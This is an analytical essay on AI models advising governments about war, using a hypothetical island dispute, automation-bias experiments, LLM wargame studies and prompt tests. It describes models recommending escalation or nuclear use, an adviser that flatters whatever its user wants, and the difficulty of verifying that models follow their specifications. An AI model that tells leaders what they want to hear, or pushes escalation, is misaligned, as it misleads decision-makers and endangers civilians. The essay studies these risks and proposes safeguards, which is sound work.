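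The models were also poor substitutes for a staff. When they simulated a team's discussion, the players rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team did. A leader who asked one of these models to simulate a debate between hawks and doves would have heard little disagreement.

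These models are now old, and few comparisons with people cover newer models. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play such games the way people do. A model has no grudge against another player and draws on more information than the best-informed official can remember. If Cohen is right, models' advice will often differ from what leaders would have come up with on their own, though it could be more cautious.

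### Who follows wrong advice?

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine, and algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's good advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging it.

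In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had been to university and were 25 or younger. The results below come from the easier trials, in which respondents could check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
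| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate the danger because about half of those trials had correct advice, so nobody could make this mistake in them. The estimates in the third row are the better guide.

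Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. But the trial counts suggest that the row includes people who were right from the start. The cadets did five easier trials each, or 1,180 in total, and about 44% of their trials came with AI advice. That makes about 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the table, so the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft hostile, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

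Cadets made little distinction between the AI and the human analyst. But they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of trials against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people over-rely on automation more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If an AI adviser had been right all spring about B's missile batteries, leaders might therefore give too much weight to its prediction in June that B would not fight back.

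In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Future generals and admirals come from this group, whereas West Point cadets are about 22 years old and do not decide whether to go to war. On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' trust averaged 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when the AI's use led to the most civilian deaths. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

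The officers rated a new technology that the Army was using in a war already under way, although Lushenko presents these results as attitudes to AI in strategic decisions. They reported only how much they trusted the technology, and an officer who reports moderate trust might still accept every recommendation when busy.

Christopher Whyte's simulations with military and policy professionals come closer to showing how officials would behave in a crisis. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when an AI had the authority to decide. When the AI only supported their decisions, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without one. The advice may have had little influence, or officials may be less cautious when a person is formally in charge. Less caution would make it easier for an opportunistic AI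 adviser to sway them.

The experiment closest to advice on starting a war comes from an undergraduate thesis, summarised in the forum post *AI-nuclear integration*. Participants had 1 minute and 45 seconds to respond to each of five warnings about North Korean missiles. In the last warning, the early-warning data did not look alarming, but some participants also saw an AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommend a preemptive strike. The thesis compared them with participants who did not see this advice, and reports evidence of automation bias. But the advice concerned an attack that seemed to be coming, and a leader might resist an AI more firmly when it recommends starting a war to exploit a rival's brief weakness.

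A rate from an aircraft-recognition test can't be applied to decisions about going to war, but even a rate as low as the cadets' could matter. If an adviser urged an attack in all 95 of the imagined disputes where a window passed without war, and leaders gave way as often as the cadets did when the AI was wrong, there would be about eight wars in addition to the original five.

### AI in the war on Iran

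The war that began in February 2026 shows how armed forces use AI under real pressure, but the publicly known uses are in targeting. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get commanders information in minutes rather than the hours or days it had once taken.

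Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

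Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and had said a human makes the final decision.

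Some of these accounts could be true together. An old file could have listed the wrong building, software could have passed it on, and an officer could have approved it despite a warning. Kahn and colleagues add that operators may follow a system too readily because their standing orders tell them to, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote the orders. They interpret Israel's use of Lavender, an AI system for finding suspected combatants in Gaza, in a similar way. According to early reports, operators approved strikes within seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that the system reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

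None of this is direct evidence about advice on starting a war. Trump had already decided to go to war by the time Maven was helping to select targets. World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran* also treats AI in strategic decisions as a separate question from AI in targeting, which has attracted much more attention. At most, the war shows that an armed force will build its routines around such a system when speed is valuable. A president decides whether to go to war far less often than an armed force selects targets, and can usually take longer to decide.

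### Haste, agreement and repeated questions

Time pressure can strengthen an adviser's influence by leaving no time to check its claims. The aircraft experiments may understate that influence, because respondents answered before they heard the advice, and people dislike admitting that their first answer was wrong. A's president might first learn of B's missing missiles from a summary with three options attached, and so have no earlier answer to defend.

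An opportunistic adviser adds to this pressure. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the speed and lack of emotion often seen as strengths of AI may be weaknesses in a crisis. Leaders may need to see the dispute as their opponents do, understand the non-material harm of war, or slow events until people calm down.

Haste can also make people ignore a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement. If A's leaders already feared an attack by B, they might dismiss a reassuring report too.

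When an adviser agrees with a leader, it may seem to have no effect, since the leader's mind does not change. But agreement can turn an inclination into a decision. Suppose A's president thinks an attack is 60% likely to be worthwhile and would order one only at 75%. An independent adviser endorses 90% of worthwhile attacks and 30% of the others, so its endorsement should raise the president's estimate to

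0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 82%.

A model that agrees with whatever its user seems to want would endorse the attack in either case, so its endorsement should leave the estimate at 60%. A president who mistook this model for the independent adviser would go to war based on their own opinion. With a cautious president, the same model would be harmless because it would encourage them to wait.

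Leaders can also keep asking until they get the answer they want. Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers to the same crisis question often differed. If a model recommends a strike in 20% of its answers, a leader who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one such recommendation. The advice then has little influence on the leader, who had already decided, but it may greatly influence colleagues who see only the chosen answer.

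### How human advisers compare

Leaders already ignore, cherry-pick and misread human advice, as Trump reportedly did with the warnings about Iran. Research suggests that groups of people can sometimes slow a leader down. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Wayne and colleagues, in which groups discussing foreign policy at first judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, then revised their judgements less when they received new information.

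Both tendencies would weaken the effect of a report that B is weak. In the earlier bargaining example, A's leaders demand 0.9 of the gas instead of 0.7 if they think B is more than 50% likely to give in. Suppose an AI report raises a lone leader's estimate of that likelihood from 45% to 60%, so the leader demands 0.9. A group might start at 40% and move only to 48%, so it would still demand 0.7, which is safer. These figures are invented. The group's stubbornness would be harmful if the report were right. A group that believes B is resolved may also be quicker to fear an attack by B.

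A group offers less protection if all its members have consulted the same model. Suppose five advisers each misjudge B 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 16% of cases. If all five repeat the same model's answer, the majority is wrong in 30% of cases, and the leader sees a unanimous staff. This could happen in the office of the official who told Vincent that all the team's work had to go through AI at least once.

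The software's influence will therefore depend on whom the leader listens to and who has the final say. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues more generally that psychology and organisational habits will shape how people use AI more than the technology will.

### Laundering a decision, or mapping its consequences

Governments use wargames to think through conflicts before they happen, and language models make them much cheaper to run. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) defines wargames as simulations of conflicts in which the participants' decisions affect what happens next. Matlin argued in a 2026 position paper that wargames can launder decisions.

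In the island dispute, laundering might work as follows. A's defence minister wants to attack in June. Staff run the crisis through a model many times, instructing it to settle the dispute on A's terms, and the minister tells the cabinet that an early strike did best in the simulations. The minister's preference now looks like a finding, so a colleague who objects seems to be disputing the evidence. The model has helped to cause the war even though no one followed its advice.

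The way people report wargames makes it easier for leaders to justify a decision by citing a model's advice. Cohen writes that professional designers care more about how players reach their decisions than about who wins, while headlines concentrate on the result. The result is also the easiest part for a minister to quote. But citing the model may not protect leaders much from blame if the war goes badly. Lushenko expects that those who adopted a machine's recommendations would still face consequences, from censure to removal from office.

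In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Leo Keay argues for using such simulations. Keay thinks AI is useful for mapping the many ways a crisis could escalate, including some that a staff working through a handful of scenarios would miss, and that policymakers are wrong to ask it to predict how a crisis will end. Keay argues that refusing to use it would mean relying on a few historical crises and small wargames in a field where mistakes are catastrophic.

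Keay ran a model through hundreds of simulations of future wars, including an American conflict with China over Taiwan in 2030. The model had material on military doctrine, past crises and earlier wargames, and had to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when one side was about to lose the regional war, well before its survival was in doubt, and their use usually stayed limited. Decisive victories were rare, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining after severe damage.

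Advice of this kind could counteract opportunism. A's leaders would have more reason to accept B's offer if they saw that most of the ways a June attack could develop end in stalemate than if they saw only how few aircraft they would lose in the first week. Keay reports that, in tabletop exercises with people, nuclear use was also most plausible when defeat was close but survival was not at stake. This agreement with the simulations is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation, because Keay designed the simulations and gave the model lessons from wargames.

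A large set of simulated futures also gives a determined leader more favourable outcomes to pick from. If 5% of 400 runs end in a quick victory for A, the defence minister can show the cabinet 20 detailed accounts of success. Ministers who see only those 20 would not know that the other 380 went differently.

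## Which advisory objectives would lower the risk?

Whoever sets up an AI adviser has to choose its objective. An adviser that seeks the best expected result for A will recommend attacking in March, because war is worth 1.4 to A and the best peace that B can credibly offer is worth 1.3. The government could instead have the adviser look further ahead, treat war as worse than estimated, allow for errors in its own estimates, or search for a settlement. Each alternative would prevent some of the wars in the earlier examples, but each also has drawbacks.

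### Looking further ahead

An opportunistic adviser neglects what happens after the first strike, so an obvious remedy is to have it assess consequences over a longer period. It would then account for B's retaliation, the air force B would build afterwards, and the neighbours that would arm or form alliances after seeing A attack a weak rival.

Let h be the harm that these reactions do to A in every period after the first. War gives A 0.7 per period before this harm. Peace gives A all of the gas in the first period and 0.3 in each later one. By fighting, A therefore loses 0.3 now and gains 0.4 − h in each later period. If the dispute lasts n periods, A attacks when

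(n − 1)(0.4 − h) > 0.3.

Any h above 0.1 keeps the peace over two periods, but over ten periods h has to be above 0.37. A longer horizon adds years of retaliation and years of owning the island, and the added gain outweighs the added harm unless the harm is nearly as great and as lasting as the gain. The German generals of 1914 were already looking three years ahead. When a rival is rising, an adviser that considers outcomes over decades could well be more warlike than one that considers them over months.

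A longer horizon helps more when the rival can still repay restraint or punish aggression. Knowing when Chupilkin's repeated game would end made models more aggressive, so it would help to remind an adviser that A and B will still be neighbours after September. Telling it to maximise A's share of the gas over the next thirty years would be riskier.

### A penalty for war

The adviser could also subtract a fixed amount, L, from the value of any plan that ends in war, on top of the costs it has estimated. Take the example in which A can demand 0.7 of the gas, which B always accepts, or 0.9, which only a weak B accepts. If q is the chance that B is weak, the high demand is now better when

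0.9q + (0.5 − L)(1 − q) > 0.7, which simplifies to q > (0.2 + L)/(0.4 + L).

Without a penalty, the adviser recommends the high demand when q is above 0.5. A penalty of 0.3 raises that threshold to about 0.71. An adviser that wrongly puts q at 0.6 would then recommend the safe demand, which would remove the 60% risk of war. Even if q really were 0.71, making the safe demand instead of the high one would lower A's average payoff by only about 0.09.

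A penalty can also compensate for costs an adviser tends to miss. The adviser that overlooked B's submarines understated the cost of war by 0.15 in each of two periods, a total of 0.3.

The penalty, L, has to be larger if B finds out about it. In the original dispute, war is worth only 0.1 more to A than peace, so a penalty slightly above 0.1 seems to be enough if B doesn't know. If B does know, the penalty also weakens A's threat in September, because B could offer 0.3 − L instead of 0.3 and A would take it. With L at 0.3, the adviser values war in March at 1.1 and peace at 1.0, so it still recommends an attack. It recommends peace only when L is above 0.4. With L at 0.5, B could keep the peace by giving A 0.9 of the gas now and nothing later, leaving A with 0.9 when war would have brought it 1.4. Few governments would keep such an adviser once they understood this.

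If A kept the penalty secret, B would still offer 0.3 in September. In March, however, B would expect an attack no matter what it conceded, so it would have a reason to strike first.

### Caution about estimates

The adviser could also treat q as unknown and judge each option by its worst possible result. The safe demand always brings 0.7, while the high demand might bring only 0.5, so the adviser would recommend the safe one. Or it could minimise regret, the gap between what A gets and what A could have got had it known whether B was weak or tough. The regret is 0.2 if A makes the safe demand and B is weak, and also 0.2 if A makes the high demand and B is tough. Any penalty for war breaks this tie in favour of the safe demand.

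Planning for the worst is much less attractive when the danger is a surprise attack. In the game based on Schelling's burglar, each side gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both strike, while a lone attacker gets 2 and its victim 0. The worst result is 0 for waiting and 1 for striking, so a worst-case planner strikes even if the other side almost certainly wants peace. A penalty for war doesn't change this, because both worst results are wars. The regret rule gives another tie, which a penalty breaks in favour of waiting. But if the gap in B's air defences makes a surprise attack worth 2.5, the penalty has to be above 0.5 for the rule to favour waiting.

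The table applies these rules to three earlier examples. In the second example, a surprise attack is worth 2.5 to A, and A sees a 40% chance that B will strike.

| Objective | 60% chance that B is weak | Fear of a surprise attack | B recovers in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average result | Demand 0.9 | Strike | Attack |
| Best average result, with a penalty of 0.3 for war | Demand 0.7 | Wait | Attack if B knows of the penalty, otherwise accept B's best offer |
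| Best worst case | Demand 0.7 | Strike | Attack |
| Smallest regret | Tie | Strike | Attack |

In the last column, caution makes no difference because nothing in the example is uncertain. If each of A's chances of winning could be wrong by 0.15 in either direction, war might bring A as little as 1.1 and peace as little as 1.15, so a worst-case planner would choose peace. But if the planner's worst case is that B rearms and seizes the whole island, peace might bring only 1.0, and the planner would attack. The advice depends on which disasters the adviser considers, and military staffs are well practiced at imagining attacks by a rearmed enemy.

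A safer rule would have the adviser recommend war only if war still looked better than peace after the adviser had shifted every estimate against war. In the original dispute, recommending war would require knowing each chance of winning to within about three percentage points, which nobody can do, so the adviser would recommend peace. However, it would almost never support force in a close case, even when force was the better choice, as it may have been for France in 1936.

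### Looking for a settlement

An adviser that seeks a settlement would look for terms that both sides prefer to war and will still want to keep later. Ordering an adviser to settle the dispute "on A's terms" would not make it peaceful. Red received much the same order in League and Dawson's third game, the only one in which the players used nuclear weapons.

In the original dispute, the adviser would need to find a way to remove the 0.15 that B would gain by breaking its promise of 0.45 of the gas after September. For instance, B might deposit assets worth more than 0.15 with a third country, which would return them only after B had kept its promise. Patell and Guest call this kind of cost reducible, because whoever pays it can recover it by behaving well. They warn that a state could wait until it gets its deposit back and then break its word. The third country should therefore hold B's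 assets until the last of the gas has been delivered. A would also have to offer a guarantee, because it could take the gas until August and then attack.

A smaller missile order, a foreign loan, or some combination of these might also work. Software can quickly search through such combinations, which is tedious work for people.

Current models may not be good at making deals, though. Restraint in a crisis and willingness to make a deal seem to be separate traits. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, Claude was among the least forceful of the eight models, but in their arms-control scenarios it declined to cooperate more often than five of the other seven. Gemini chose "no escalation" in 58% of its answers about crises, more than any other model, but turned down arms control 69% of the time.

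Some of these refusals may have occurred because the models could choose only cooperation or non-cooperation. When Jensen and colleagues reran a few of the arms-control questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A staff that wants its adviser to find settlements should let it propose its own terms.

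B can exploit an adviser like this by prolonging talks until the missiles arrive. If B conceded half of the gas during a summer of talks and 0.3 afterwards, A would end up with 0.8. The adviser could insist that A receive all of the gas while the talks last, which would give B less reason to stall. It could also set a deadline, but that would bring back the time pressure that makes windows dangerous. With some rivals, no settlement would last, and some settlements suit both governments but not the island's inhabitants.

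### Tests of gentler instructions

Several researchers have tried to make models less aggressive by changing their instructions or settings. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 experiment by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, in which models ran eight invented countries. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, partly because its makers had done little to train it against harmful answers. Each simulation lasted 14 days, and each country chose from 27 kinds of action, scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

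Elbaum and Panter first lowered the model's temperature, which makes its choice of words less random. Separately, they added short passages to its instructions. One summarised research on escalation in about 50 words. In two others, they told the model to write down private thoughts before acting, in one case about balancing its objectives against unwanted reactions from adversaries and in the other about ways to de-escalate. They ran each version ten times.

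| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Private thoughts on objectives and reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write about the problem worked much better than giving it theory to read. Nuclear attacks also fell to zero with the instruction about de-escalation, from an average of 0.08 per country in each simulation, or about six across all ten simulations. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

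That conclusion goes further than the results. Even in the best versions, tension rose over the 14 days to a final score of about 6.5, compared with 11.1 without any change. The score measures only escalation, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the countries achieved their aims. All eight countries ran on the same model with the same change, so no restrained country faced an unrestrained one. GPT-5.2's losses to Claude in open-ended games suggest what might happen if one did. The simulations also began from a neutral situation, so they don't show what the model would do with a window of opportunity.

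Lowering a model's temperature could reduce or increase the risk. Less randomness makes a model give its most likely answers more often. Because a single nuclear attack scored 60, removing a few rare attacks could have lowered the average score considerably. But if a model's most likely answer is to strike, a low temperature would make it recommend a strike more reliably. Jensen and colleagues, who ran every model at temperature 1, found both patterns. DeepSeek gave 78% of its nuclear recommendations on questions to which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so less randomness might have removed many of them. Gemini, however, was the most consistent model in the crises and recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

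Later tests on larger models have been less encouraging. In *To Nuke or Not to Nuke*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the strategy game Civilization V, in which models set their willingness to use nuclear weapons on a scale from 0 to 100. They had 13 models replay 130 tense moments at which a model had raised this setting, with different instructions. Adding a sentence about the catastrophic harm of nuclear weapons lowered the setting by an average of 9.5 points. Deleting the written reasons for the previous turn's decisions lowered it by 7.1, even though another model had often written them. Together, the two changes lowered the setting by more than the sum of their separate effects, but no combination reliably prevented escalation.

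The results also varied considerably between models. Gemma-4 and MiniMax-M2.7 responded only to the deletion. The warning lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's setting by 22.5 points, but by only 3.1 when the instructions also said that its actions had real consequences. That is worrying because a military staff's questions do have real consequences. Among the answers that discussed ethics, those that called the situation critical had settings about 21 points higher than the rest, other things being equal. An opportunistic adviser given an ethical warning could therefore mention the ethics and still recommend the strike because time is short. Chen and colleagues advise against relying on prompts as safeguards.

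The results in Civilization V may be weaker partly because the changes were a smaller share of what the model read. Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800, while each change in Civilization V made up less than 1% of the text the model read on a turn. A real intelligence file would probably be longer still. The Civilization study was also a harder test because it began at moments when a model had already escalated.

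Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, gave eight models differently framed versions of a dispute over Greenland. Threats, economic pressure and similar moves made up 10.7% of actions in the neutral version, 28.6% when the text presented an American takeover as a real possibility, and 10.9% when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Adl and Williams interpret the last figure as evidence that legal language can offset coercive language, but the two were in separate versions of the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that. About an eighth of the English-language games also appear to come from a stand-in program that produced mock answers. The finding that coercive framing makes models more aggressive is more useful, since a briefing about B's missing missiles would probably frame the crisis that way.

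### Organised disagreement

Governments were trying to correct one-sided advice long before AI. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) proposed turning the quarrels between departments into a balanced debate in front of the leader. The leader would have to make sure somebody argues for each serious option, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they distort the decision.

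The second of these tasks becomes more important with AI. If A's defence ministry has software that turns satellite images into a strike plan within minutes, while the foreign ministry has a few officials with telephones, the debate will be lopsided even if the meeting is fair. Giving the foreign ministry the same data and software would help. A custodian also has to look after the process, a job that Moens studies in Jimmy Carter's presidency in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*. A's custodian would need to read the instructions that each ministry gives its model, because a few words can change the advice.

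An easier check is a second model instructed to play devil's advocate and argue for waiting. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research, finds that devil's advocates somewhat reduce conformity but are difficult to use well. During the Vietnam War, American officials grew used to hearing the resident doubters and then carrying on as before. A model would be even easier to ignore, since everyone would know it had been told to disagree.

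The second model would be more useful if it could concede. Suppose A's president thinks there is a 50% chance that an attack would be worthwhile. The second model argues for waiting, but concedes in 60% of the cases where an attack would be worthwhile and in 10% of the others. The president should raise the estimate to 86% if the model concedes and lower it to 31% if it doesn't. A model that always argues for waiting leaves the estimate at 50%, unless its reasons contain something new.

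The second model should preferably come from a different company, so that it is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. The Civilization results suggest that it should also not see the first model's reasoning, which might lead it to the same conclusion.

Adding an adviser can change what the others recommend. In the formal model of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an adviser who expects the decision-maker to consult an AI as well shifts their own recommendation away from what they expect the AI to recommend. If A's air force chief wants to send 60 aircraft, expects the second model to suggest 20, and knows that the president tends to average the two, the chief will ask for 100. This exaggeration has less effect when the president gives the AI more weight.

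The most direct remedy for opportunism is to require that every recommendation to use force reach the president with an account of B's likely response, the harm it would do, and the supporting evidence. In the submarine example, such an account could have prevented the war. Elbaum and Panter came closest to testing this rule. Their instruction to think about adversaries' reactions lowered escalation by 28%.

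A required forecast can still be wrong, as some forecasts of GPT-5.2's last moves were in *AI Arms and Influence*. Staff could keep a record of an adviser's past forecasts so the president knows how far to trust the next one. The president can also disregard a forecast.

How the adviser presents its case matters too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources. It also cites a test in which three measures against over-reliance generally failed to make people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision. A fluent paragraph about B's likely response might therefore reassure the president without informing anyone, so the rule should require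 sources that an official can check.

### Whether a rival could believe it

All of these measures could make A less likely to attack, but they reassure B only if B knows about them and believes they will hold. Patell and Guest offer the fullest analysis of this kind of problem, but they write about a state with a large lead in AI, where the stakes are far higher than in the island dispute. Applying their reasoning to a government's advisers is an inference.

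A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word. A's president could publicly promise not to exploit the gap in B's defences, knowing that an attack could cause a scandal. In Patell and Guest's model, this works only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain an aggressive government would expect from breaking the promise. An aggressive government would then keep the promise too, so B would not need to know which kind of government it faced.

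Money that A spends regardless of what it does later is a much weaker signal. Suppose A pays for an expensive, well-publicised programme to make its adviser cautious. A peaceful government would pay for this to avoid a preventive attack by B. An aggressive government would pay as well, because it has even more to gain if B stays calm until A is ready. B therefore learns nothing about A's intentions from the spending. Patell and Guest find the same weakness in costs that a state pays every year, such as the upkeep of an AI safety office.

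A promise not to attack can fail when power shifts, even if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose that in February neither government's analysts think B is weak, and A would get 0.6 from either peace or war. A promises not to attack and would lose 0.2 by breaking the promise. In March, A's software discovers that B's missiles are gone, so war would now give A 1.4. That is 0.8 more than peace, four times the penalty. A promise meant to survive such a discovery needs a penalty that looks absurdly high beforehand.

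Elections and new ministers can also change a government's intentions, and a software update can change its adviser. If A replaced its models as quickly as the US Department of War wants to replace its own, a rival that had studied A's adviser in May might face a different one in July. In a version of the model where a restrained government may turn aggressive, the rival should hold off only if the chance of that change is no greater than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from being exploited. If B puts the harm from war at 0.1 and the harm from exploitation at 0.5, it should hold off only while it thinks the chance is 20% or less. Patell and Guest suggest renewing reassurances through regular diplomatic contact, though they regard private assurances alone as cheap talk.

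A could also publish its adviser's rules. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American models, the documents that set out how developers intend the models to behave. A's specification might require the adviser to report B's likely response and forbid it to recommend an attack merely because B is weak. A public procedure for changing the rules, with an audit whenever a rule is removed, would make it harder for A to drop them quietly.

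But B would have trouble checking that the software followed the document. Training does not reliably make models follow their specifications, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo some of that training. B would also need to be confident that A had no second, secret adviser. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method currently exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. Even if B could verify the adviser perfectly, A's president could ignore its advice.

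Publishing the rules also shows B how to exploit them. If B knows that the adviser's penalty for war is 0.3, it knows that A will make the high demand only if A thinks B is at least 71% likely to be weak. A weak B then has good reason to act tough, since that could save it a fifth of the gas.

Limits on weapons are easier to check than limits on advice. Patell and Guest consider weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and point out that such a weapon would have to detect whether an attack had happened, which either side might fake. A weapon that works only in certain places needs to detect only its own location. A's simplest equivalent would be to move its bombers out of range for the summer, because B can watch airfields much more easily than it can inspect software. Moving them would weaken A's threat in the negotiations.

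A might give up less by posting a deposit. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house AI chips in another jurisdiction, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its commitment. A could do the same in a neutral country. The chips would have to be worth more to A than the gain from attacking and be out of reach of A's forces.

A's legislature could discourage an attack by insisting that the president consult it first, but the effect would depend on how the requirement was worded. Patell and Guest discuss an American bill from 2014, never enacted, that defined a significant armed conflict as an operation lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. A quick strike on B's airfields might not count under that definition.

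But B doesn't need certainty, and as Patell and Guest point out, the reassurance has to last only until the balance changes. In the surprise-attack game with the original payoffs, B strikes if it puts the chance of an attack by A at 60%, but waits if it puts the chance at 45%. Distant bombers and a promise endorsed by A's legislature might lower B's estimate that far, and the bombers would have to stay away only until September.
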